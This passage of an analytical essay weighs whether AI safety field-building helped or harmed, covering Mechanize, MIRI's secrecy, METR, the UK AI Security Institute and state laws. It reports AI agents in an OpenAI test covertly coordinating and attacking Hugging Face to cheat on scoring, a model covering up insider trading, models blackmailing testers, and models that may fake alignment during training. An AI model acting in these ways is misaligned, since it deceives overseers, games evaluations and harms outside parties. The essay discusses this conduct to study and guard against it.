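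She bases her positive verdict on her overall impression of what groups concerned with global catastrophes have achieved. She advises sceptics to judge programmes one at a time, because someone who dislikes most of them may still find a few worth supporting. This advice is more useful to a donor choosing the next grant than to someone judging whether past grants did more good than harm.

In the comments, apparently speaking for herself, she argued that future capacity-building will speed up AI much less than past work may have done, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now work on AI and invest in it. She also expects most programmes to add far more to the supply of people working on these risks than to AI capabilities. Her first argument is convincing for an ordinary graduate, who is now one of many people an AI company could hire, but less convincing for someone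 who starts a company or has a rare skill.

### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka had defended the field's record against the charge that it was to blame for the leading AI companies, but he was much less positive about the programmes as a group. He thinks some kinds of capacity-building are predictably extremely good, while others are predictably extremely bad and undermine what the good kinds have achieved. For example, if the field sends its recruits to build AI, it may lose any trust it has earned by warning honestly about the technology.

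Habryka's short test is whether a programme mainly sends people where they gain by building stronger AI or where they gain by accurately informing others. The 2017 grant to OpenAI did badly on this test. He stressed that it was only the best short version of his view. He was fairly confident about whole classes of programme, but he expected many individual organisations to turn out the opposite way from the rest of their class.

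Tarbell seems to pass this test, since journalists are supposed to inform other people, though newspapers also reward them for attracting attention. A fellowship that sends many of its graduates to leading AI companies does worse. University groups are hard to classify because their members go on to different kinds of work. Gabriel Wu, for example, directed Harvard's AI safety group and now works on alignment at OpenAI.

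The test is useful because a funder can apply it before knowing how a career will turn out. But a safety job at an AI company can fail the test and still be worth taking, especially if alignment is at the middle level of difficulty. The test is a better guide if alignment is hard or infeasible in the time available, because a slowdown may then depend on public understanding.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

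Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI's data on AI trends should have been easy to justify, because the data let people on all sides see what is happening. But in April 2025 three Epoch staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs through reinforcement learning. The company hoped this would fix some of the weaknesses that keep AI from doing most jobs, such as unreliability and trouble carrying out long plans. According to Fortune, Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large", citing the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year.

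The founders expected automation to produce explosive economic growth and much higher living standards, and wanted this to happen as soon as possible. One of them, apparently Barnett, has argued that this is not reckless. He doubts that any single AI will be able to overthrow governments. He expects even misaligned systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, much as people do with each other. He also gives great weight to people alive today, who might die before their diseases are cured if progress is slower. He would not accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction to cure ageing, but he thinks the real trade-off is much more favourable.

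He also believes alignment is probably easy. He argues that people can judge an action more easily than they can come up with it, so they should be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to supervise the next one. A critic replied that researchers had tried something similar with a chain of language models, each supervising a stronger one. The chain helped with chess puzzles but not with the kind of reward model used to train ChatGPT. This result is a reason not to rely on the idea, though it doesn't prove that the idea will fail with better models.

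Many people in effective altruism were angry. One said that Mechanize, like Anthropic, was a company that people from the movement had started and that would make AI more capable. An account that appears to be Barnett's says that a prominent member of the movement called him a "sellout and traitor". Others thought the criticism was unfair because the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years, and Epoch AI had never promised to slow AI down. If so, the founders had acted on beliefs that their funders could have known about.

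The critics also questioned Epoch AI itself. It publicly wished the founders luck, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at the group, wrote, "on net I support faster development of AI". He said he had helped start Epoch AI to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. One commenter pointed out that in early 2023 the group had been raising money to cover its work until September 2025. If its views changed during that time, it might have been spending donations from people who would no longer have given them. But those donors did receive the research on AI trends that they had paid for.

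Critics say Coefficient Giving paid Mechanize's founders while they developed knowledge and reputations that they later used at the company, though there is no good evidence that it funded Mechanize itself. How much harm those payments did depends on whether the founders would have started a similar company anyway, and whether Mechanize succeeds.

The earlier model, with its 1,000 safety researchers, can be used to estimate the possible harm. Suppose Mechanize has a 5% chance of bringing dangerous AI one month closer, and the support for Epoch AI was responsible for a third of that. The expected loss is about half a day, or 1.4 researcher-years of safety work. Epoch AI's data could easily be worth more than that to the field. But if the chance is 50% and the speed-up is six months, the expected loss is about 30 days, or 83 researcher-years, and the grants look much worse. These numbers are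 invented, but most such ambitious start-ups fail, so the first case seems closer to the truth.

Habryka's test would not have caught this problem, because it covers only the incentives in someone's current job. Epoch AI's staff had good reasons to be accurate while they worked there, but they were also learning to measure which tasks AI could do, a skill relevant to Mechanize's plan to sell benchmarks and training data. A funder could also ask what a grantee's staff would be able to build if they left.

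It would be harder to know what to do with the answer. Coefficient Giving could have supported only researchers who wanted AI to slow down, but Sevilla thought that having staff with different views helped Epoch AI predict what would happen. People who fear AI also relied heavily on Epoch AI's work, for example in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI. They might have had less useful data if the funder had chosen researchers for their opinions.

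## Research that was held back

Some safety researchers tried to avoid speeding up AI by keeping results private or by not pursuing promising ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made keeping results private its official policy in November 2018, when its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research.

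### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. It wanted to build AI that people could understand from the start. The researchers wrote software to test their ideas but did not expect it to do anything commercially useful soon.

MIRI could not tell whether success in its alignment research would also make AI more capable, and it explained the problem with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which tracks how large a computer's rounding errors might be, makes calculations safer but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without worry. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the systems that can. If a theory of alignment turned out to be like probability theory, publishing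 it might bring dangerous AI closer in ways nobody could foresee.

MIRI also held research back so that its researchers could think more freely. They reported that they shied away from whole areas when they had to worry about where an idea might lead, and that closed retreats helped. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time, and few outsiders seemed to want the write-ups. MIRI expected that holding research back would substantially hurt recruitment, fundraising and outside feedback, but thought its research would go faster overall.

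The project progressed too slowly. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed", because he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project.

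It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but one forum commenter pointed out that few people had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Paul Christiano and a few others had engaged with it, and they already doubted that it would succeed. The secrecy did make the failure less useful to everyone else, because without the technical details outsiders could not work out which of Soares's three explanations was right, and so which approaches to avoid.

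### Money, staff and influence

MIRI's funding held up. It received about $6.4 million in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser, although it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. But more than two thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Secrecy may leave an organisation dependent on a few big funders, because they can ask for private briefings while small donors have to rely on public information.

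Recruitment did not collapse either. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published six months after the policy, reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. This is weak evidence, because some of the three had probably joined before the announcement, and there is no way to count the people the policy may have deterred from applying.

MIRI later gained influence through policy work and public warnings, which did not require anyone to see its private research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that it now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had taken their warnings more seriously than the leaders had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on TIME's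 website for a week, and Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI. MIRI was still concentrating on policy and public warnings in autumn 2026.

Secrecy probably reduced MIRI's influence over technical research. MIRI published some theory, such as Scott Garrabrant's work on what separates an agent from its surroundings, but said its public work was not representative of the whole. Researchers elsewhere therefore had little chance to build on the work that MIRI's leaders considered most promising.

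A small team that later worked with Soares also kept his ideas private. One member afterwards guessed that Soares's way of thinking had roughly a 15% chance of helping capabilities research. If it did, the member put the chance of it reaching the wider field at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to many people. The combined risk was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without it, a difference of about five percentage points. The member concluded that the team should have shared more. But the worry was reasonable, because even a small risk of speeding up AI a lot could outweigh the benefits of a project that was itself unlikely to succeed. Soares replied that he thought some of his ideas might speed up AI, though most ideas don't work.

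### Whether an early push compounds

In 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture made a general argument for restraint in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that AI progress follows a rising curve, so a small push early on can bring the date when AI becomes dangerous much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph cut the remaining time by a third to a half, and also argued that if growth is exponential, compounding doesn't matter in the way Conjecture described.

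Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that dangerous AI is eight doublings away. A discovery that makes AI systems 10% more capable would bring forward the arrival of dangerous AI by about 50 days, whether it came today or seven years from now, because a 10% improvement saves the same fraction of a doubling at either time.

Conjecture replied with an example in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other AI investment also grows by 20% a year, the extra money remains the same share of the total. The critic asked why a discovery made later should still attract only $2 billion.

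Another commenter suggested that Conjecture might be right if growth is faster than exponential. In the second row of this table, the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, as it might if AI systems did more and more of the research.

| How capability grows | Time lost to a 10% push eight years before dangerous AI | Time lost to the same push one year before |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 50 days | 50 days |
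| Growth rate rises with capability | 266 days | 33 days |

So an early advance matters most if it raises the later rate of progress, for example by attracting lasting investment or helping to automate research. ChatGPT plausibly attracted such investment. A minor training trick that companies would soon have found probably does neither, so Conjecture's argument gives less reason to withhold it.

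Conjecture also rejected the excuse that someone else would soon do the same work. Few people were working at the frontier of machine learning before ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea could go unused for some time. And if every safety researcher accepts the excuse, their small contributions add up. For example, if ten safety teams would each find the same technique a week apart and everyone else would need a year, the first team could delay it by only a week by holding back alone, but all ten together could delay it by a year.

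Soares argues for preserving serial time because adding more researchers cannot replace it, and this leads him to a more selective kind of restraint. He supports some theoretical research even though it might help capabilities, as long as researchers don't publish large advances. He expects unusual research to be less likely to speed up AI, but to speed it up more if it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea. Keeping an unusual idea secret should therefore delay AI for longer than keeping a popular one secret.

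### What a ban on side effects rules out

The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argued that fear of speeding up AI had become too harmful. It urged people to stop asking whether an action would bring AI closer and ask only how to reduce the risk. It argued that worried people who refuse to publish or take influential jobs leave the research and the companies to people who worry less. It also claimed that fear distorts judgement, because people readily believe in an indirect harm, such as a paper that helps a competitor, but doubt equally indirect benefits.

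A commenter replied that it makes no sense to ignore how much time there is for safety research, because that time helps reduce the risk. Some work shortens it negligibly and brings a large benefit, while other work shortens it a lot for little benefit. The commenter decided case by case what to publish, and found this stressful. If an idea was both important and dangerous, one option was to keep it private until someone else published it, and only then discuss the safety research that depended on it.

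A strict ban would exclude much alignment research. Like Michael Nielsen, Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks that almost any progress on alignment also makes AI more valuable. In his comments on *What just happened?*, he added that forbidding certain questions makes for bad science. Researchers who study how to align a model keep encountering questions about what makes it capable. They can avoid those questions or answer them in secret, and he thinks either choice slows science.

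He gave RLHF as an example. If researchers had skipped it and gone straight to debate, they might have seen good results without knowing whether debate had helped or human ratings alone would have worked as well. This is a fair point about experiments, but it shows only that researchers needed to test the simpler method, not that they had to publish it or put it in a product.

In the earlier model, a loss of three days means the field loses about eight researcher-years of work. A safety method with that side effect is worth developing if it saves other people more than eight years of work in total, which a method used by the whole field should easily do. Anyone who refused all such methods would give up practical ways of making AI safer and gain very little time. They might also leave unused potential that someone could exploit suddenly later, though how much that matters is disputed.

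### Credit for a step not taken

Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled that at the group's first retreat, in early 2023, members discussed giving language models space to write down their thoughts, building software around the models, and fixing their weaknesses at long tasks. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents.

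Kulveit said the group got "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if it had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money from 2023 to 2025. Its funding increased in 2026, and it is now growing. Another commenter tallied its total funding at around $2 million, so donors had not ignored it, but they were presumably funding its theoretical work rather than rewarding its decision not to pursue those ideas.

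ACS probably did not delay AI by much, at least with the first idea. By April 2023 Conjecture was already describing how AI companies trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. Richard Ngo gives an earlier example of research being held back. He says Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicise it widely out of concern about speeding up AI. Conjecture thought the technique's slow spread had drastically slowed progress, but its critic asked what evidence Conjecture had for this.

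The time between a private discovery and someone else's publication is a rough upper limit on how long silence delayed a technique. It is a much weaker guide to how long silence delayed dangerous AI, which depends on many other advances. Companies might also have ignored Janus, or needed larger models before the technique was useful. Written reasoning later gave researchers a way to monitor models, so keeping the technique quiet may have delayed some safety work too.

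One commenter suggested that researchers could prove they had held back an idea by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a written description of it. The code does not reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving the idea was good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something they didn't intend to use. A third commenter thought that having an idea is only a small part of making an advance. A hash also cannot show whether a researcher kept quiet out of caution or was just busy.

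Even well-informed people can misjudge who held back research. Ngo first contrasted Janus and MIRI with Dario Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to withhold a paper on how language models improve as they grow, but he later retracted this because of new evidence. Another participant proposed penalising harmful work instead of rewarding restraint, since a published paper or a product can at least be examined. The penalty would still depend on a guess about what would have happened without the work.

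Ngo thinks communities that do reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep giving up money and status. He expects many to persuade themselves that the better-rewarded work is harmless. He also notes that people listen to Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo accepts that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice, and mentions that Ben Hoffman, who criticised the OpenAI grant in 2017, received little attention from the wider community.

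If Kulveit is right, funders could go beyond praising people and pay for several years of research without requiring publications, so that a group could withhold results without risking its budget. But they would need to inspect the work privately to tell a cautious group from an unproductive one.

### When silence is worth the delay

If alignment is easy, holding research back does little good, because researchers will solve it in time anyway. It may even do harm, because a company cannot adopt a safeguard it doesn't know about.

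At the middle level, the value of secrecy depends on how much sharing helps. Sharing a method that most safety researchers can use should make up for a lost month, because even a small gain in productivity is enough, as with RLHF. Secrecy makes more sense for a result that would help capabilities teams a lot but only a handful of safety researchers.

Restraint is most valuable at the hard level, where the theorists in the model had only 18 days to spare. But theorists who hide their work from each other can lose far more than a month. MIRI spent about three years on a project that it then largely abandoned. If open discussion had exposed a fatal flaw two months sooner, it would have saved more time than a month's speed-up took away. As a compromise, MIRI's policy allowed sharing findings with other closed research groups. That could bring some criticism without telling AI companies, as long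 as the groups included people who disagreed.

If nobody can solve alignment in time, keeping techniques private only delays the danger. The delay is useful mainly if governments use it to agree on a halt. People who gave up money and recognition to avoid speeding up AI may be more convincing when they ask companies to stop. But they also need evidence that alignment is too hard. A detailed public account of what MIRI tried between 2017 and 2020, and why it failed, could have provided some.

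## Evaluators, public institutes and laws

Governments are unlikely to agree on a slowdown unless someone they trust outside the AI companies can tell them how dangerous the models are. Supporters of field-building count model-testing groups, public institutes and laws among its biggest successes. People from the AI safety field helped create most of these, though the money behind them is often harder to trace.

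### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. According to the encyclopaedia entry *METR*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI's alignment team in 2022 to start it as a division of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and the division became independent in December 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy executive behind the OpenAI grant, was an unpaid adviser. METR's profile of him, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president.

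METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with the think tank RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, which specialise in this field, and general foundations such as Pew and Packard. It does not name Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. METR might therefore have found money without Coefficient Giving, but its founder and the organisation that first hosted it both came from the field. Without them, companies would still have tested their own models, and a security firm might eventually have offered outside tests.

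METR takes no money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. It also refuses donations from those companies' employees, though it was open to them within limits when Barnes described its policy in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes*.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test on a large number of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them so that they could cheat.

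Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

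OpenAI also set limits. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

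OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described what the company still had not disclosed. Without METR, the public would still have known about the attack but would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is much larger than its American counterpart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while the American institute will receive about $10 million this year.

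Rishi Sunak, who created the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, traces it to a 2023 meeting with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who told him that progress in AI was surprising even them. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says the institute made an existing taskforce permanent. The government had first wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. The emphasis moved towards safety after Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the taskforce.

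Several people he worked with came from the safety field. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), a critical account, points out that Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce and that his Alignment Research Center was one of the government's partners. Geoffrey Irving became the institute's chief scientist and explains his decision in *Why I joined AISI*.

Field-building money also reached the institute indirectly. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that people who took BlueDot's courses now work there, and that the institute has taken up a line of research Redwood pioneered on keeping safeguards effective even if a model tries to defeat them. Coefficient Giving also supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check models for dangerous hacking and biology skills before release.

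Britain would probably have set up some kind of public AI body without the safety movement's work, because ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and Sunak heard the warning from the heads of three AI companies. But that body might have had fewer staff who knew safety research, and it might have concentrated on helping British companies build AI. If the movement takes credit for the warning, it must also take responsibility for helping to start the three companies.

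UK AISI tests leading models before and after their release. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it shares its findings so the companies can fix the problems. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. It published the results within a week of Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Other countries have copied the institute. Australia opened its own centre the year after the institute's chief technology officer visited.

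However, the institute has no power to regulate companies, so it can't stop a release. Companies don't tell it how they train their best models, and it keeps much of its own research private. It also struggles to recruit, because it pays staff below the senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. Many of its staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies.

### A letter from AI company employees

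On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signers include Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

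There is little evidence that field-building led to this letter. Google DeepMind's head of AI safety signed it, but the signatures don't show who first proposed it, who paid for it or how many signers entered AI through a safety programme. Alumni of MATS, one such programme, can't account for most of the signers. By the earlier estimate, about 357 of them work in safety or security. If a third of those worked at the leading companies and all of them signed, they would be only about a tenth of the original signers.

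The field may have had more influence through its ideas, since safety researchers had spent years developing arguments that a worried engineer could use in 2026. Without the movement, Anthropic might not have existed, in which case fewer people would have signed the letter, but there might also have been less need for it.

The signers asked for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, but did not promise to do so. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world will need to pace AI at some point. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that companies and governments need to prepare now, because by the time a slowdown is urgent they may be unable to coordinate or may have only much worse ways of doing it. Amodei's September essay went further than the letter, but its proposal also depends on other companies and governments agreeing.

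### Laws in Illinois and New York

On 6 July 2026 Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, sponsored the California law, according to the Tom Steyer campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the Illinois law. The group's head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director had also worked there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The group's funding is harder to trace than its people because it does not disclose its donors.

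New York's law had broader support. State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for it, credited parents across the state. Parents would probably have pressed for some kind of AI law even if nobody had funded AI safety, but such a law is less likely to have dealt with mass casualties.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker. The version that Tech Brew (2025) described in November would have banned the release of models that posed a catastrophic risk. New York later amended it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the laws of New York, California and Illinois as largely the same. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes California's as mainly a transparency law.

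The Illinois law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), the danger that most worries the AI safety field. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in immediate danger. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

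The Illinois law had not taken effect by autumn 2026. It starts to apply in January 2027, and the published plans and audits become compulsory only in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6% of that revenue.

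It is also unclear who will do the audits. In Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), an industry representative objects that no American company is accredited to audit frontier models. METR has some of the necessary skills, but it refuses payment from the companies it assesses, and that policy may be hard to reconcile with a law that has developers hire their own auditors.

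OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously. Their support could mean that the safety field has persuaded them, or that the bill would require little of them. Other parts of the industry are fighting regulation harder. Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million from investors and AI companies, targeted Bores when he ran for Congress, and that he lost his primary. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

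### Whether outside tests reassure people too much

An outside evaluation can make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Commenting on a forum copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

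METR itself has asked for more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. Wisor points out that they check only whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a bad plan could pass and still release something dangerous.

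Whether evaluation does net harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a company with no outside test would hold back one in ten of its dangerous models because its managers felt uneasy. If there is a test, the company releases every model that passes. The test then does a lot of good if it catches six in ten dangerous models, but does harm if it catches only one in twenty. Companies in a close race rarely hold back a model out of unease alone, so even a weak test probably helps. A greater worry is that legislators might respond to a reassuring report by dropping a law that would have done more good than the test.

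Defenders of evaluation reply that companies have paused training or shelved models because of the evidence it supplied, but this is only partly true of the events of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, two days after the METR team's last visit, so the team's private findings may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI already knew that its agents had attacked another company, which was reason enough to pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company started its largest planned training run on 28 August.

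In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to shelve the release to OpenAI's own tests, so the decision is better evidence for the value of safety teams inside companies than for the value of outside evaluators.

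METR's report may matter more for what governments do next, because a detailed public account makes the Hugging Face attack harder to ignore as a warning. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### What a delay is worth if alignment is hard

If alignment is hard, a slowdown can restore lost time, which more technical research cannot do. In the earlier model, for example, the theorists needed only 12 more days.

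OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, but it probably delayed dangerous AI by less than that. It covered only part of the company's training, and a company that pauses alone can delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over the next company. If a rival is five days behind, a two-week pause adds at most five days of delay. The letter and the laws matter because they could lead to a slowdown that covers every company, although neither has done so yet.

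If evaluators, institutes and campaigners together had a 5% chance of bringing about a one-year slowdown, the average gain would be about 18 days. But theorists who are 12 days short would get the time they need in only one case out of twenty, so this kind of work can't reliably make up for time that other field-building takes away. If nobody can solve alignment in time without a slowdown, though, even a 5% chance of one would help far more than adding researchers.

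### Where the money went

Most fellowships train researchers, and most field-building money seems to go to technical research. Coefficient Giving has recently highlighted four large grants: $160 million for Irving's new organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood, $68 million for Epoch AI and $10 million to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Only Epoch AI's grant, about 22% of the total, goes mainly to informing people outside the field. METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project was roughly a ninth of the grant to Irving's organisation.

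These four grants are only part of Coefficient Giving's spending. It also funds AI policy work, which its published totals for technical safety, security and field-building do not appear to include. It gives a good reason for not funding all such work itself: a policy group's donors affect who will listen to it. A conservative group, for example, benefits from having conservative donors. The Washington Examiner's article illustrates the problem by presenting Beckstead's years at Open Philanthropy as a link to the political left.

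Coefficient Giving also says that it lacks promising applications, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps that nobody has offered to fill. But 80,000 Hours reports that thousands of people applied for one round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. A donor who thinks alignment is hard could therefore do more by paying experienced people to start and run such programmes than by funding another cohort of technical researchers.

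## How hard alignment appears to be

Researchers who disagree about the difficulty of alignment mostly agree that current AI models behave fairly well. They disagree about whether this will last once models do things that people cannot check. Whether building the field of AI safety has done more good than harm depends partly on who is right.

### The case for easier alignment

Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research and the nonprofit FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage. His reasons are that new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat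 better than the last ones. If a model turns out badly, he thinks its developer can find out why and try again.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access that year to a model built for long tasks after it failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The correction worked because the failures were visible and the company could recover from them.

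In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models mostly misbehave when the situation suggests that someone wants them to. He cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a model, playing a stock trader under pressure to make money, traded on an illegal tip and covered this up. The model almost never behaved this way when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso says the detector kept working throughout, although the training could have taught the model to fool it.

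He also thinks models learn what people consider good and bad from the text they train on, so developers don't have to teach them human values from scratch. That solves a problem that worried researchers in the 2010s. But a model, like a con artist, can understand what people value without caring about it.

Researchers can also experiment on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that exploit the biases of their reward models. They then trained it to show some of the behaviours in the documents, and it picked up the others by itself. Because the researchers had chosen the flaw, they could check whether a method for finding or removing it worked. Hubinger hopes good traits will spread the same way, from behaviour people can check to behaviour they can't.

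### The case for harder alignment

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, also thinks current models are "pretty well aligned". But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he argues that researchers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. When people can read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong, they can try a fix and check whether it worked. They can't do this once a model's work becomes too complicated for them to judge.

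In early 2024 he listed three ways training could give a model bad goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of bad goals | Estimate in early 2024 | What he has concluded since |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, before any other training | 5–10% | Less likely than he thought, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a badly behaved character the model knows from its text | 10–15% | It happens, but so far people can easily detect it |
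| Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested because developers do little of it |

If the three dangers were independent, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic was about 32–43% in 2024. Lowering only the first estimate brings this to about 29–39%. The good news about prediction therefore reassures him only a little, because most of his worry was about the other two dangers.

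He expects companies to want an AI that can run a business for years, and doing this well requires gathering resources and influence. He worries that enough training on such long tasks may produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes those goals before its release. If it behaved well, training would no longer correct its goals, because training rewards only the good behaviour.

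Hubinger also expects models that play badly behaved characters to become harder to catch. He thinks models that blackmail people in tests are partly imitating AI villains from fiction. A more capable model could instead imitate how a real superintelligence with bad goals might act, and hide its intentions much better.

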